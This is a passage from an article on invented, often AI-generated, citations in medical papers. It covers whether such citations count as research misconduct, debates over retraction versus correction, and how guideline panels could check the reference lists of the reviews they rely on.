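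The US government has defined research data as recorded facts that scientists accept as necessary to validate findings. In most papers, citations don't meet that definition because they only give background or credit earlier work. In a review, however, the cited papers are what the authors study, so Resnik and Hosseini think that citing an invented paper can amount to inventing data. They say the same of bibliometric studies, which look for patterns in publications.

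The other difficulty is the author's state of mind, since most authors don't intend to cite nonexistent papers. The US Public Health Service defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini think an author who doesn't check a language model's output is indifferent to that risk, because the models are well known for inventing references.

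Resnik and Hosseini admit that this reading of the rules is new and perhaps radical, and that they used to hold the opposite view. The people who wrote the definition in 2000 probably weren't thinking of anything like it. Findings of misconduct based on recklessness alone are also rare. Another objection is that universities could be overwhelmed by allegations. Resnik and Hosseini reply that they aren't asking anyone to search old papers for culprits, and that a false citation that doesn't serve as data needs correcting but isn't misconduct.

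Their argument works best for systematic reviews, where the included studies clearly are the data. It is weaker for narrative reviews, in which many citations only provide background, as they do in other papers. To decide whether a false citation counts as invented data, an investigator would therefore have to look at the sentence it supports, not just at whether the paper is a review article.

Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of JAMA Pediatrics, call for a stricter response in the comment that The Lancet published with the audit. Awesome Capital's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that they regard any invented citation in a published paper as a sign of research misconduct, want it handled as such, and want journals to retract any paper found to contain one. They argue that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper and that retractions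 might make other authors check their references more carefully.

That might well work as a deterrent, but the rule is too blunt. It would have made Topaz a suspect in a misconduct case if an editor hadn't caught the false reference in his commentary. Renee Hoch, who leads publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct requires an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it has occurred. (The US rules also accept recklessness, so intent in the everyday sense isn't always necessary.)

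Automatic retraction could also damage the evidence that guidelines use. If a journal retracted real trial A, from the early-walking example, over an invented reference in its introduction, reviewers would remove a sound trial from their meta-analyses. With few trials in the pool, that could change the conclusion. If journals retracted papers based only on the audit's software, roughly 250 of the 2,810 retractions could be mistakes, given the software's error rate.

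Topaz's own position avoids most of these problems. He told Retraction Watch that journals should retract a paper when the false references are central to its conclusions, as in the urinary-diversion paper. He thinks a public correction may be more proportionate when a paper has only one or two incidental ones. Resnik also wants the decision to depend on what the citation supports. This approach is slower than applying a fixed rule because someone has to read and judge each paper.

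Cabanac's view is closer to Bauchner and Rivara's. He told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated citations is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts" and has no place in the literature. But he wants publishers to issue a prompt warning, known as an expression of concern, and then decide between correction and retraction. This would suit guideline panels well, because they would learn of the problem while the journal was still investigating.

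Journals need to make their corrections public. Resnik and Hosseini warn against "stealth corrections", in which a journal changes a paper without saying so. A guideline panel that had already downloaded the earlier version would never learn that the journal had removed a reference.

### Pressure to publish

Flemyng, of Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that academia also has to address the pressure behind the false references. Researchers need more publications and citations, so she isn't surprised that "corners are being cut and outputs are not fully verified". Neither of the large audits measured authors' incentives, so they can't show how much of the rise this pressure explains. But the pressure would help explain why honest authors skip checks and why paper mills have customers.

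If Flemyng is right, automatic checks will solve only part of the problem. An author in a hurry can run the same software before submitting, find that a reference doesn't exist and replace it with a real paper that has a suitable title. The new reference would pass the first two layers of Jung and colleagues' procedure, even if the author had never read the paper and it didn't support the claim. The journal would have fewer fabricated references and more unsupported citations, which are harder to find.

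### Rules for guideline writers

Organisations that produce guidelines have begun to set rules, mainly for their own use of AI. The Guidelines International Network connects more than 100 such organisations. Its principles for using AI, set out in *Guidelines International Network*, are meant for every stage from planning a guideline to evaluating its effects. EBGH's *Attenzione all'intelligenza artificiale in medicina* (2025) reproduces part of the text, which advises developers to learn the limits of AI tools and not to treat using them as an "all-or-nothing" decision.

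The network is also extending its joint checklist with McMaster University for guideline developers. According to *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist*, the extension should help panels plan their use of AI and report it openly.

Planning and disclosure would help if a panel member asked a chatbot for sources, but not with the problem Topaz described, in which the false reference is already in a review that the panel cites. A panel could avoid AI, report this truthfully and still repeat a claim based on an invented study.

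To guard against that, a panel would have to check the reference lists of the reviews it relies on, which needn't take long. Ten reviews with 100 references each would mean running 1,000 titles through a checker. If the software flagged 1.3% of them, as GPTZero's did for the ICLR submissions, someone would have to look up about 13 by hand. The number would probably be higher in medicine, where reviews cite more reports, books and foreign-language journals than computer science papers do. The panel could then read most closely the papers that support its recommendations.
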